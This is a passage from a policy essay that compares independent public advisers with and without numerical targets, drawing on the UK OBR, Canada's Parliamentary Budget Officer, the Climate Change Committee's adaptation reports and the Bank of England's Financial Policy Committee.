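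Beetsma and colleagues acknowledge that cause and effect are hard to separate. Two-thirds of the 39 councils they counted worldwide at the end of 2016 had started after 2007, many of them because EU law required a body to monitor fiscal rules. The same debt crisis could lead a country to tighten its rules, set up a council and cut its deficit. Controlling for the strictness of the rules helps separate these effects, but they could not find a variable that affected whether a country had a council without also affecting its budgets.

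Another limitation for catastrophic risk is that every country in the sample had fiscal rules. The results may show what happens when a country with a numerical target adds an independent adviser, but they can't show how an adviser would do without a target.

### Councils without rules

At the end of 2015, Canada, South Korea and South Africa had fiscal councils but no numerical fiscal rule. Three countries are too few for a regression, but a 2025 dispute in Canada gives some idea of what such a council can do.

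Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer publishes independent forecasts and estimates the cost of policies. In September 2025 the interim officer, Jason Jacques, told MPs that he did not know whether the government still had any fiscal anchors. The government had delayed its budget, and its earlier commitments on debt and deficits no longer seemed to apply. A few days later his office forecast that the deficit would rise from C$51.7 billion in 2024–25 to C$68.5 billion in 2025–26, and that debt would grow faster than the economy. Jacques called the outlook unsustainable, and his remarks received wide coverage.

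The office could still measure the deficit, show which way debt was heading and warn about it, but it couldn't say how far the government was from meeting its own commitment, because it was unclear whether the government had one. The lack of a fiscal anchor became part of the criticism, as the lack of resilience targets did in the UK National Audit Office's report.

Canada's November 2025 budget set two fiscal anchors. The government would cover day-to-day spending with revenue by 2028–29, and the deficit would keep falling as a share of GDP. Within two weeks, the Parliamentary Budget Officer put the chance that the deficit ratio would fall every year at less than one in ten. The office also said the government had defined investment too broadly. Under the office's narrower definition, total investment was about C$94 billion lower, and the government would not balance its day-to-day budget.

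Jacques probably does not deserve all the credit for the new anchors, since the governing Liberals had already promised in the spring election campaign to balance day-to-day spending. But the anchors allowed the office to give more specific warnings. In September it could warn about the direction of the public finances, and by November it could tell ministers that they were likely to miss their own targets. However, ministers had written those targets themselves and had chosen a definition that made one of them easier to meet.

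### The mini-budget of September 2022

On 23 September 2022 the UK chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year without an OBR forecast. The government had not asked for one, although the OBR had offered to prepare it. Investors sold government bonds, interest rates rose sharply, and the Bank of England stepped in to buy bonds. Kwarteng and the prime minister, Liz Truss, both lost their jobs within weeks.

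At the time, the UK had fiscal rules, a fiscal council (the OBR) and a bond market. The rules did not stop the announcement, and Kwarteng said he would show later how he would meet them. Without a new forecast, there was no official figure for the shortfall. The OBR still had full legal independence, but it did not control when it would publish a forecast.

Bond investors could see without the official forecast that the tax cuts were large and that the government had avoided independent scrutiny, and they could raise its borrowing costs within hours. The missing forecast probably made the reaction worse, but it is hard to estimate by how much, because interest rates were also rising in other countries and pension funds that had to sell bonds quickly made the fall in prices steeper.

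Kwarteng's successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the tax cuts and published a full OBR forecast in November. He also loosened the rules, so that debt had to be falling in the fifth year of the forecast instead of the third. Markets stayed calm. Investors seem to have cared more about the reversal and the return of a credible forecast than about the old target, but Hunt made all these changes within a few weeks, so nobody can separate their effects.

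That November, Hughes told MPs there was a strong case for requiring an up-to-date forecast alongside any major fiscal announcement, except in an emergency (Dunton, 2022, *OBR head makes case for rule change after disastrous mini-budget*). Parliament later passed the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*, which created what the government calls a "fiscal lock". If ministers announce measures that cost at least 1% of GDP in any year and the OBR has not yet assessed them, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and publish its own estimate of the cost. The threshold is now about £32 billion. Temporary emergency measures are exempt, but the OBR can still act if it reasonably disagrees that there is an emergency.

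A body that advises on extreme risks could, like a fiscal council, have the power to publish against ministers' wishes. It would be much harder to reproduce the pressure that bond markets put on governments, because running down vaccine stocks does not immediately raise a government's borrowing costs.

### Gaming the rules

Fiscal rules provide some of the clearest examples of Goodhart's law, because a chancellor can satisfy a rule about a forecast without changing how much the government borrows today.

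One way to meet a fiscal rule is to promise discipline later. Until October 2026, the UK's rules applied to a fixed year, 2029–30. That year is now the third year of the forecast, and the target year will now move forward annually. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee warned in April that a government can meet a rolling debt target with promises it never keeps, according to WiredGov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026). If debt only has to fall in the third year of each new forecast, a government can keep postponing the measures needed to reduce it.

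The target year is fixed, but the date when the OBR expects the current budget to reach surplus has slipped. In October 2024 it expected a surplus in 2027–28, by November 2025 in 2028–29, and by October 2026 in 2029–30. Each forecast still met the rule. Shocks and decisions to postpone tax rises and cuts explain some of the delay. Dunton (2025), in *UK’s capacity to absorb economic shocks is shrinking, OBR chair warns*, reports that Hughes told MPs in 2025 that successive governments had shown "a de facto willingness" to let debt rise despite repeated five-year plans to reduce it.

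Ministers can also count on future decisions that they will probably not take. The OBR has to base its forecast on the government's stated policy, which includes a rise in fuel duty in 2027, although governments have cancelled every planned rise since 2011. Without the fuel duty increases, the headroom would be £10.2 billion instead of £14.5 billion. Current plans also imply that the day-to-day budgets of departments without special protection will fall by 2.6% a year in real terms over the last three years of the forecast. Avoiding real cuts to these budgets would cost £11 billion in 2031–32.

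A third approach is to change how debt is measured. Since 2024 the debt rule has used a measure that subtracts financial assets, in place of a narrower one. The Treasury's *Budget 2026* says that debt will be lower in 2031–32 than it is now, which is true on the new measure (82% of GDP, down from 83%). The OBR says that debt on the older measure will be no lower, at about 96% in both years. The change doesn't affect whether the government currently meets the rule, since debt falls in 2029–30 on both measures, but it lets ministers present the whole period more favourably.

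If none of this is enough, a chancellor can rewrite the rules, as several have. Hughes told the Treasury Committee that "my heart sinks" whenever people discuss a new set (City AM, *Made to be broken?*). He would prefer to keep the current ones, though he has called them "among the loosest" the country has had (City AM, *Former OBR chair takes aim at Rachel Reeves’ fiscal rules*). A loose rule that lasts may be more useful to a council than a strict one that each chancellor replaces, because it allows comparisons over time.

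The forecasts also affect how officials work. Care England's *The UKs fiscal framework* (2025) summarises evidence that two economists, Zaranko and Miller, gave to a parliamentary inquiry. Zaranko said the system favours policies whose economic effects the OBR can measure over smaller or more innovative reforms, and that governments treat a better forecast as money to spend. Miller complained that officials spend too much time gaming the OBR's estimates. Because of concerns like these, the Future Governance Forum's *Do the UK's fiscal rules need to change?* recommends relying less on fixed numerical targets and more on judgement.

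The usual reply is that a council makes gaming visible. Much of the evidence against the government comes from the OBR, including the headroom that would remain if fuel duty did not rise, the implied cuts to departments and the postponement of the surplus. Without a council, outsiders would have to find these weaknesses in the Treasury's own forecasts. Without a rule, ministers would have less reason to use such tricks, but critics would also find it harder to say what ministers had gained from them.

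The OBR has published the cost of freezing fuel duty, but this has not stopped the government from counting the planned increase towards its headroom. Requiring firmer plans may do more. Under the charter, the Treasury must now hold a spending review every two years and set departments' budgets for at least three years. From the next review, a chancellor who relies on cuts in the target year will have to say which departments will bear them.

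## Climate adaptation, where the same committee had no numerical targets

Most fiscal councils have a rule to check the government against. The Climate Change Committee has one for emissions, which the law limits in tonnes, but not for adaptation to floods, heat, drought and the other effects of warming. The law, the committee and the governments it advises are the same in both cases, so this is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of advice with and without a numerical target.

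### The adaptation cycle

The government must assess the risks of climate change every five years and then publish a National Adaptation Programme for dealing with them. The third risk assessment, in 2022, covered 61 risks and opportunities, about half of which urgently needed more action. The third programme followed in July 2023 and runs until 2028. It covers England and matters the UK government handles for the whole country. The environment department, Defra, coordinates it. Ministers can also direct bodies such as infrastructure operators to report how they manage climate risks.

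The committee reports to Parliament on progress every two years, and the government must reply. According to the Climate Change Committee's monitoring framework (2026), ministers need not accept the committee's exact recommendations and can pursue the same ambition another way. That is reasonable if the ambition is measurable, but otherwise nobody can check whether the alternative would achieve it.

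A vague ambition probably also makes a programme harder to challenge in court. Campaigners who argued that the third programme breached people's human rights lost their case (Gabbatiss, 2025, in *CCC*). But the successful cases against the government's emissions plans relied on duties in the Climate Change Act, so the lack of a numerical target may not explain the different results.

### 40% of actions, on paper

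In March 2024 the Climate Change Committee published its first assessment of the third programme. The consultancy ADAS had listed the actions that the risk assessment suggested for the next five years and graded how far the programme committed the government to each, from "not addressed" to "fully addressed". The programme made significant commitments on about a third of the actions, and on about 40% of those for the most urgent risks.

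This figure measures commitments, not progress on the ground, because ADAS looked only at the published programme. The committee also warned that the grading took a lot of judgement. A percentage of actions gives a large flood scheme the same weight as a new piece of guidance.

The committee also judged the programme against six requirements of its own. The programme met one, by acknowledging all 61 risks and opportunities. It partly met three, on governance, monitoring and later improvement. It failed the other two because it had few new commitments and no measurable goals for any sector. The committee wrote that the lack of a measurable vision "will prevent effective delivery" by public agencies, councils and companies, and would make progress hard to assess. The Institute for Government's *Adapting to climate change* also criticised the lack of an overall vision. This matters because the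 think tank does not share the committee's interest in being given a target.

The claim about assessment is close to self-evident. The committee offered little direct evidence for the claim about delivery, which is a prediction that people would have done more if given a goal.

### Scoring without a target

The committee still had to report on progress, so it wrote its own list of outcomes for a well-prepared country, such as "Buildings do not overheat". It gave each outcome one grade for policies and plans and another for delivery. The table shows how many outcomes received each grade in the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in adapting to climate change* (2025).

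| Grade in 2025 | Policies and plans | Delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 3 | 0 |
| Partial | 15 | 6 |
| Limited | 18 | 19 |
| Insufficient | 9 | 12 |
| Unable to evaluate | 1 | 9 |

An adviser can evidently produce a damning scorecard without official targets, but the grades do not show how far "limited" is from "good". Almost every indicator the committee used lacked a target, and for nearly all the outcomes the government had not made clear which indicators it considered important or what level they should reach.

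The nine outcomes that the committee could not evaluate for delivery include overheating in buildings, heat in cities, the vulnerability of telecoms equipment and disruption to food imports. For these outcomes, the committee lacked data as well as a target. No national body regularly publishes figures on how many buildings overheat, whereas the government has to publish the country's emissions every year. The comparison between emissions and adaptation therefore partly reflects this difference in data. A target might give officials a reason to start collecting the data, but until they did, the committee could not measure progress against it.

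In 2023 the committee graded 45 outcomes, and most kept the same low grades two years later. Three delivery grades rose and one fell, excluding outcomes that the committee could not evaluate in 2023 and changes in its labels. Eleven grades for policies and plans rose and four fell.

All five of the downgrades involved an official target or a legal deadline:

- Water companies were cutting leaks too slowly to meet their own sector's target, which lowered the delivery grade for the water system.
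- Two grades for water plans fell because the companies' new spending settlement did not contain enough credible ways to meet the targets for leakage and demand.
- The grade for plans against river and coastal flooding fell after the flood defence programme reduced its projected targets.
- The grade for marine plans fell because of missed statutory deadlines.

The committee could show that things had got worse in these areas because there were definite commitments to compare them against. This supports the argument that measurable targets help an adviser do its job. The cases are less encouraging about whether targets improve results, since the water companies missed their target and the flood programme lowered its targets as its budget shrank in real terms.

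The three delivery grades that improved did so for a different reason. Infrastructure operators' reports on their climate risks showed that they were starting to work out how a failure in one network, such as electricity, would affect another. This is a process standard without a number, and it led to more delivery upgrades than any target did. However, the operators had mostly shown that they understood the risks better, not that they had reduced them.

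The government's record on the committee's recommendations is stronger evidence that specific advice and a duty to reply are not enough. In 2023 the committee listed 89 actions to close gaps in the government's planning. Gabbatiss reports that by 2025 the government had achieved four and made partial progress on 14, leaving 71 in neither group.

### What the committee asked for

In its 2025 progress report, the committee told the government to develop overarching adaptation objectives before the end of that year. Each objective needed a date, a definition of the weather the country should be able to withstand, a way to derive measurable goals for each sector, and clarity about what government, companies and households had to do. In August the responsible minister agreed in *Letter from Emma Hardy MP to Baroness Brown* (Hardy, 2025) that the approach needed strengthening. The government asked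 the committee for guidance on the level of warming and the timescale to plan for.

Baroness Brown, chair of the adaptation committee, replied on 15 October in *CCC letter to Minister Hardy* that the objectives should at least prepare the country for the weather extremes expected if warming reaches 2°C by 2050. According to Envirotec, the committee also wanted planners to anticipate 4°C by the end of the century. It proposed a 2050 deadline for preparedness, with quantified milestones every five years so that no government could leave the work to one several elections later. Departments would need to be clear about their own roles.

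In May 2026 the committee published *A Well-Adapted UK*, which divides the country into 14 systems such as health, transport and water. Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) counts 20 objectives and 39 targets in it, although the committee's monitoring framework refers to 21 objectives. The committee used existing government targets where it could find them and proposed its own where it could not. It will now assess progress against these targets, but ministers can fairly answer that they never agreed to many of them.

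### Three of the targets

The committee wants heat deaths in 2050 to be no higher than they are today. An outcome target is feasible here because heat, unlike a severe pandemic, kills people in the UK every year. The London School of Economics cites a current range of 1,400 to 3,000 heatwave deaths a year, which could rise to between 3,800 and 10,000 by 2050 without further adaptation. If the low and high ends of the two ranges correspond, the country would have to prevent about 2,400 to 7,000 deaths a year by 2050 to keep the number at today's level.

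Independent researchers can check the result by comparing official death figures for hot days with the number they would normally expect. But the weather makes a single year's figure unreliable. The Climate Change Committee's *Response to the government’s new climate adaptation package* cites a Met Office estimate of more than 2,700 heat-related deaths in England and Wales in the May and June heatwaves of 2026 alone. A government could meet the target because of a cool summer or miss it because of a hot one, regardless of how much it had done to adapt, so an average over several years would be fairer. The target also needs to define which years count as "today", because the present range is so wide that the choice of baseline could determine whether the country passes.

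Hello Rayo's *UK way of life at risk due to climate change* reports a capability target with a set level of risk: by 2040, water supplies should be able to withstand a one-in-500-year drought. Such a drought has a 0.2% chance of happening in any year, and about a 2% chance of happening in the ten years after 2040, so nobody can check whether the target has been met by waiting for one. Water companies have to simulate the drought, and regulators have to judge whether the simulation is credible. An MP cannot make that judgement, but can look up whether a company is reducing leaks. Leakage will therefore probably feature in more arguments than the target itself, although it is only a proxy for surviving a drought.

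The third target is that all emergency services should be equipped to meet all weather events by 2030. Counting boats, pumps and protective clothing would measure inputs rather than capability, and "all weather events" is too broad to test. To make this a real capability target, the committee or the government would have to specify an event, such as three days at 40°C with wildfires near a city, and have the services run an exercise against it. Otherwise, each service could more or less declare itself ready. The committee's target for schools is much easier to check because it sets a range for indoor temperatures of 16°C to 25°C by 2050, which any teacher can measure with a thermometer.

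Setting each target also means deciding how much harm the country will accept. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST advice on climate adaptation and resilience* points out that protecting everywhere against every risk is neither affordable nor worth the cost. Under a target of no increase in heat deaths, the country would accept the deaths that already happen, and under the drought target it would accept shortages in anything worse than a one-in-500-year drought. Engineers can estimate the cost of each option, but they cannot decide how much harm is acceptable. That is a good reason for ministers to adopt the targets themselves, and it may also be one reason they have been slow to do so.

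### The government's answer so far

In its *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* of 29 October 2025, the UK government agreed to set measurable objectives, with delivery plans, but only in the fourth programme, due in 2028. It said it first had to agree which level of warming to plan for, but did not explain why the remaining steps would take until 2028. The Institution of Civil Engineers noted in *UK govt response to CCC progress report 2025* that attention seemed to have moved to the next programme, with minimal changes to the current one.

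On the same day, the government published its plan for meeting the carbon budgets, but for adaptation it promised only to set objectives later. The delay is still easy to see, because the committee had asked for the objectives in 2025. When a recommendation has a date, an adviser can check progress against it, even if only to see whether ministers have produced the required documents.

When *A Well-Adapted UK* came out, the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, made no new financial commitment and pointed to a record £2.65 billion for flood defences, according to cmscoms. That figure measures spending, and without an agreed target for flood risk the public cannot tell whether it is enough. In 2025 the committee had asked for long-term targets on the net change in flood risk, which would count homes that become exposed as well as homes that gain protection.

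The government went further on 13 July 2026, when Defra's *Building a more resilient UK* (2026) announced that every department would plan for at least 2°C of warming by 2050, as the committee had advised, and repeated the promise of measurable objectives in 2028. The government also set aside up to £30 million for better evidence, including £17 million for a centre to study which adaptation measures work. The committee welcomed these steps and said the country needed significantly more funding. It had estimated that its own package would cost £11 billion or more a year, about 36% of it in areas that the public sector has tended to fund.

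Since then the government has set up a flood and drought taskforce, announced in Defra's *New taskforce to boost Britain’s resilience to flooding and drought* (2026). It has not yet set the objectives, and the Act will be 20 years old by the time they are in place.

### Few targets anywhere

The committee commissioned the consultancies AtkinsRealis and Climate Sense to identify existing targets and indicators. Their *Review of adaptation targets and indicators* (2026) found that the UK has few robust targets for objectives themselves, especially outside more heavily regulated sectors such as water and energy. Many sectors have nothing specific to measure progress against. Most indicators track actions, the conditions that enable them, or risks, and do not directly track progress towards an objective. An official can therefore report how many flood plans councils have written and how many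 homes lie in flood zones without knowing whether the plans have made the homes safer.

Few other countries have set numerical targets for adaptation. ClimateXChange, which advises the Scottish Government, published a review of 22 national adaptation plans. So few contained quantitative targets that the researchers added nine regional and local governments to the sample. Germany became the first country with measurable targets in its 2024 strategy, which took two years to develop. According to early accounts from Germany, the process improved coordination between ministries.

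The review concludes that setting adaptation targets is as much a governance problem as a technical one. It argues that targets work best when they are part of the plans and budgets departments already use, each has an owner, and an independent body scrutinises them. It also recommends pairing long-term outcomes with near-term delivery targets. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers interviewed people from seven jurisdictions and surveyed Scottish experts, mostly in government, receiving 11 responses in one round and 13 in the next. They could hardly have shown that targets reduce damage, because almost no country has had them for long enough.

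### Cause or symptom

Emissions, which had a numerical target, fell under the committee's oversight, while adaptation, which had none, stalled. The target may not explain the difference, because the two subjects have also differed in almost every other way since 2008.

The Institute for Government's *The UK is forgetting the dull bit of climate change policy* (2026) lists several differences between how the UK has treated emissions and adaptation. Emissions got their own government department in 2008, while adaptation stayed with Defra, where at most a handful of people worked on it. Adaptation has no dedicated budget and no protest movement. The committee's role in adaptation came from an amendment to the climate change bill. The Institute for Government has also pointed out that members of the adaptation committee are paid less than those who work on emissions. Baroness Brown described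 adaptation in 2021 as "under-resourced, underfunded and often ignored", according to Carbon Brief's *CCC*.

A government is unlikely to set itself a demanding target on a subject it cares little about, so the lack of targets may be another result of adaptation's low priority. This would fit with the Institute for Government's proposal to put the Treasury in charge of adaptation because it can make other departments pay attention. The Institute also doubts that a simple target would suit adaptation.

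The nature of adaptation could also explain both the missing target and the slow progress. The Climate Change Committee's *British way of life under threat from heat, flooding and drought* (2026) warns that by 2050, 92% of homes are likely to overheat and peak river flows will be up to 45% higher. These risks have no common unit, while emissions from cars and cattle can be added up in tonnes. The benefits of adaptation are also local, since a flood wall in York does not protect Bristol, and each project needs separate decisions by councils, companies and landowners.

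The influence may also run the other way. Some of the attention that emissions receive could result from having a target, because net zero gave campaigners a slogan and ministers a promise to keep. The committee also looks for monitoring and clear timelines when it assesses plans, so a missing target can directly lower a grade, regardless of actual progress on adaptation.

Evidence from within adaptation helps a little, because it holds more of these factors constant. Regulated infrastructure and publicly funded areas such as flood defence have most of the better grades for planning and many of the targets. But they also have regulators and steady funding, and no outcome in any area has a "good" grade for delivery. Overall, the comparison is strong evidence that an adviser without a target struggles to show a shortfall, but weak evidence that the missing target caused the shortfall.

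The 2028 programme could provide better evidence if it sets measurable objectives for some areas and not others. Researchers could then compare how delivery changed in each group. If delivery improved faster in the areas with targets, on similar funding, that would suggest the targets had an effect. Researchers would have to check whether ministers had chosen to set targets in areas that were already improving. Comparing Germany with neighbours that have similar weather and budgets could provide a similar test.

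The opposite experiment may already be under way, with attention rising but no new targets. The summer of 2026 was the UK's hottest since records began in 1884, with wildfires across 23,000 hectares and nearly three-quarters of England and Wales in drought, according to the Environmental Audit Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). That committee of MPs is now asking, among other things, how the government should measure progress on adaptation. If low priority was the real obstacle, spending and delivery should start to rise before the new objectives appear in 2028. In December, New Economy Brief's *Taking climate adaptation seriously* (2026) criticised the policy response to the heat, describing a ban on disposable barbecues as the main measure. However, a few months is too short to build a reservoir or cool a hospital, so the Climate Change Committee's next progress report, due in 2027, will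 be a fairer test.

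## Financial stability oversight without a numerical goal

Without targets for adaptation, the Climate Change Committee struggled to show how far ministers had fallen short. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) has no numerical goal either, yet it has changed how British banks lend and how much capital they hold. It became a statutory body in April 2013, and its job is to protect the country from another financial crisis like that of 2007–08. It is probably the best counterexample to the view that overseeing the risk of a rare disaster requires a measurable target.

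### One bank, two kinds of goal

The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to keep inflation at 2%. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor has to send the chancellor an open letter explaining why and what the committee is doing about it. Anyone who sees the monthly inflation figure can tell whether a letter is due. When inflation passed 11% in October 2022, it was clearly off target, though people could argue about whose fault that was.

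The FPC's objective is to help the Bank protect and enhance the stability of the UK financial system, mainly by finding and reducing systemic risks (dangers to the whole system or a large part of it). HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) describes the purpose as avoiding serious interruptions to payments, to the flow of money from savers to borrowers, and to insurance. The remit does not define "serious", so no level of instability obliges the governor to write a letter.

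By law, the FPC must also avoid significantly harming the finance industry's ability to support growth. A long period of calm would therefore not prove that the FPC had done well, because it might have achieved that calm by restricting lending too much.

### Recommendations and directions

*The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) describes the committee's powers. The UK's two main financial regulators are the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms behave.

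| Power | Who receives it | What they must do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation to the two regulators | PRA and FCA | Comply as soon as reasonably practicable, or tell the FPC why not | Limit on large mortgages, 2014 |
| Recommendation to anyone else | The Treasury, the Pensions Regulator, the Bank itself | Nothing, since they have no statutory duty to reply | Safer pension fund investments, 2022–23 |
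| Direction | PRA and FCA | Obey | Minimum leverage ratio for banks, 2015 |

The FPC can give directions only on the tools that Parliament has approved: capital requirements for particular sectors, limits on banks' leverage, and some limits on mortgages. By September 2024 it had never used its powers of direction over sectoral capital requirements or mortgages. It had made 24 recommendations since 2013, about two a year. An interim committee had made 25 in 2011 and 2012.

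Recommendations have sometimes worked even when the recipient had no duty to reply. After the September 2022 mini-budget, liability-driven investment funds made the fall in government bond prices much worse. Pension schemes use these funds, often with borrowed money, to match the pensions they will have to pay. The FPC recommended that the Pensions Regulator make sure the funds could withstand higher interest rates, and in March 2023 it recommended that the regulator's remit include financial stability. By June 2024 the funds had become so much more resilient that the FPC closed two of its recommendations. But everyone involved had just lived through the crisis, so this is weak evidence that the Pensions Regulator would have acted on the same advice in a quiet year.

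### The mortgage limit

In June 2014 the FPC recommended that the PRA and FCA limit loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of each lender's new residential mortgages, by number. A household with an income of £40,000 reaches that threshold when it borrows £180,000. The PRA responded with rules and the FCA with general guidance.

The limit matters for the whole economy because heavily indebted households may cut their spending sharply in a downturn and make it worse. It is also easy to check. If a lender's share reached 16%, the regulators would know it was one percentage point over the limit, and the FPC could ask them what they were doing about it.

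However, the number is part of the recommendation, not the FPC's goal. Whether the share is 14% or 16%, it does not measure how stable the financial system is. The 2022 crisis, for example, started in pension funds, which the mortgage limit does not cover.

The FPC also chose the number itself and can change it, whereas a carbon budget needs Parliament's approval. Bailey (2025), the governor and FPC chair, told the chancellor that the committee had recommended letting individual lenders make large loans a bigger share of their lending. In October 2026 a new chancellor, John Healey, asked the FPC to consider how the limit could do more for home ownership "without prejudicing financial stability". Nobody has defined how much instability is too much, so the FPC has to decide for itself how far it can loosen the limit.

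An adviser with no overall target can still usefully copy this approach. When a recommendation includes a quantity, outsiders can check whether it was followed, even if they cannot check whether it was enough.

### Capital and stress tests

The FPC's other numbers mostly concern capital, the money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators usually compare it with risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a requirement of 13% needs £13 billion of capital. The leverage ratio compares capital with the bank's total unweighted exposures, in case the risk weights are wrong.

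The table shows the main measures. The proposed changes to leverage come from the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026). A systemic buffer is extra capital for banks whose failure would do the most damage.

| Measure | Level | Change in 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark for Tier 1 capital (the highest-quality kind) across the banking system | About 13% of risk-weighted assets | Cut from about 14% in December 2025 |
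| Countercyclical buffer, which the FPC can cut in a crisis | 2% | None |
| Minimum leverage ratio | 3.25% | Proposed cut to 3%, plus a new 0.25% buffer that banks could use in a crisis |
| Leverage pass mark in the stress test | 3.25% plus 35% of a bank's systemic buffer | Proposed change to 3% plus 40% of that buffer |

Capital requirements are input targets, while a stress test is closer to a capability target. The Bank has run stress tests since 2014. It describes a severe recession or market shock, and the banks estimate the losses they would suffer. The Bank combines these with its own estimates to work out how much capital each bank would have left, then compares that amount with a pass mark called the hurdle rate. The FPC and the committee in charge of the PRA help to choose the scenario, challenge the results and decide whether banks need more capital. The Bank concluded from the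 2025 test that the banking system could keep supporting the economy in conditions materially worse than expected.

Stress testing solves part of the problem with rare disasters, because the Bank does not have to wait for a crisis to get a result. But the result depends on the scenario and the pass mark, which the Bank controls. For a bank with a systemic buffer of 2%, the leverage pass mark is now 3.25% + 0.35 × 2%, or 3.95%. Under the proposals it would be 3% + 0.4 × 2%, or 3.8%. If the bank's ratio fell to 3.9% in the test, it would fail under the current rules and pass under the proposed ones, with no change in its finances. The Bank says the new formula is meant to stop other rule changes from making the test harder to pass, but anyone comparing results from different years would still have to allow for the new formula.

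### Where the 13% comes from

The FPC chose its capital benchmark by weighing costs against benefits. More capital can make borrowing more expensive, which slows growth, but it also makes crises rarer and less costly. The committee looks for the level most likely to maximise growth in the long run.

When MPs questioned the one-point cut in January 2026, Bailey said that the estimates ranged from about 12% to 16%, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He attributed half of the cut to better measurement of risk and half to dropping an earlier assumption that British banks would become more important to the global system, which had not happened.

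The benchmark also depends on confidence in the UK's "resolution regime". This procedure, in place since the crisis, deals with a failing bank at the expense of its investors instead of taxpayers. Bailey said that without it the previous benchmark would have been 19% instead of 14%, a difference about five times as large as the cut that MPs were asking about.

John Vickers and David Aikman, both former colleagues of Bailey's, thought the cut was a mistake, and Bailey said he did not think they fully believed in the resolution regime. Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor, replied that the regime had been tested in 2023, when the authorities dealt with the failure of Silicon Valley Bank UK without risking public money, though he acknowledged that it was not one of the world's most important banks. Some respondents to the Bank's review pointed out that authorities abroad had intervened extensively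 outside their formal regimes in recent banking failures. Nobody can be sure how well the regime would work for a giant bank until one fails.

Even so, the benchmark made scrutiny easier. One MP, Yuan Yang, could ask why it had gone from 14% to 13% and whether the real motive was growth. Another, John Glen, could report that bankers wanted a further reduction. Neither would have been able to be so specific if the FPC had only said that banks were resilient. However, the MPs had no agreed measure of stability for judging whether 13% was enough.

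In November 2026 the FPC completed its review and proposed changes that would lower major banks' Tier 1 requirements by about half a percentage point, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). The Bank warned that going much further would put both stability and growth at risk. The FPC had announced in July that it would report on capital requirements for domestic lending. Healey asked it for further proposals on the subject in October, and the November package included one. Because the FPC's announcement came before Healey's request, the proposal doesn't necessarily reflect political pressure.

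### The search for indicators

The Treasury Committee's *Financial Services Bill* (2012), published before the FPC had its statutory powers, observed that the inflation target made it easy for outsiders to judge the Monetary Policy Committee. The MPs accepted that an equivalent for financial stability would be hard to find, and they did not propose particular indicators. But they wanted the law to require the Treasury and the FPC to agree on a set, so that Parliament and others could assess the FPC's performance.

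The Bank of England's governing body supported the use of indicators but warned against "hard wiring" too narrow a set into legislation. The government replied that the Financial Policy Committee would publish indicators anyway, and that the Treasury could suggest more in its annual remit.

The MPs had more success in asking that the FPC be required to explain itself if it rejected the Treasury's guidance on how to interpret financial stability. They argued that this guidance would matter a great deal because nobody had defined the term. The government amended the bill accordingly, so the FPC itself has a comply-or-explain duty towards the Treasury. Most independent advisers want the reverse, with ministers having to answer them.

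The FPC now publishes indicators, such as credit as a share of GDP and the capital ratios of major banks. These help readers follow the risks, but they do not define success.

More than a decade after the MPs' report, Bank staff returned to the problem in *Review of the analytical framework supporting financial policy* (Bush, Hüser and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that the FPC's objectives could be interpreted in many ways, which could make it harder for the committee to judge how serious a threat was or how well the committee itself was doing. They did not regard this as a fault in the remit, since a financial system can become unstable in so many ways. But they thought well-defined objectives would help the committee set priorities and resist undue pressure to loosen or tighten its policies.

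They contrasted this with monetary policy, where economists broadly agree on a "loss function", a formula for how bad an outcome is. A common version is:

*L* = (*π* − *π*\*)² + *λx*²

Here *π* is inflation, *π*\* is its target, *x* is the gap between the economy's output and its sustainable level, and *λ* is the weight policymakers give to that gap. A lower *L* is better. Economists have no comparable formula for financial stability. One attempt includes the difference between how much borrowers and savers would each benefit from spending a little more, which is very hard to measure.

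Bush and colleagues proposed three remedies:

- Describe more precisely what success and failure would mean for the financial services that households and businesses rely on.
- Develop indicators of how well the system performs when a shock hits. A good indicator would be closely related to people's welfare, possible for policymakers to influence, and simple to measure reliably. One example is the share of payments that providers complete as promised.
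- Work towards a simple loss function that could rank different threats, while accepting that it would never be definitive.

The payments indicator is promising because people make payments every day, so it would produce data even in calm years. Most of the other outcomes are visible only after a shock. Bush and colleagues point out that no operational failure, such as a cyber-attack, has yet done serious harm to the wider economy, which leaves little evidence for estimating the damage from one. They add that it would be wrong to conclude from this that the risk is low. A better list of indicators would not supply the missing evidence.

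### How far the example carries over

The FPC shows that comply or explain can work without a numerical goal, but it does so in unusually favourable conditions.

The regulators who have to comply with the recommendations also help to write them. The FCA's chief executive and the deputy governor responsible for the PRA are both voting members of the FPC, and the PRA is part of the Bank. By September 2024 the committee had reached every decision by consensus, without a vote. A regulator is unlikely to reject advice that its own chief has just approved. Ministers who receive a report from an outside body have no such reason to accept it, and they also have to fund what it recommends.

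Besides making recommendations, the FPC sets the countercyclical buffer and can now issue a binding direction to a regulator that refuses to limit risky mortgages. The possibility of a direction may make its recommendations more persuasive even if the FPC never issues one. A statutory adviser on extreme risks, as defined here, would have no such powers.

Banks also produce a lot of data. The Bank can examine individual loans, and financial crises have happened often enough around the world for researchers to identify some of the warning signs. Several of the FPC's indicators correlate with the likelihood of a crisis or the depth of the recession that follows. An adviser on a catastrophe that has never happened would have to rely much more on models and judgement.

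Finally, the FPC started work soon after a disaster in which, by Ramsden's figure, the government used £137 billion of public money to support the banks, so people had already seen what failure looked like. Bush and colleagues warn that as memories of a crisis fade, complacency can lead to pressure for looser policy. Recent requests for easier mortgages and lower capital requirements fit that description, although they may also be reasonable responses to a safer banking system.

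### Success or the absence of a severe test

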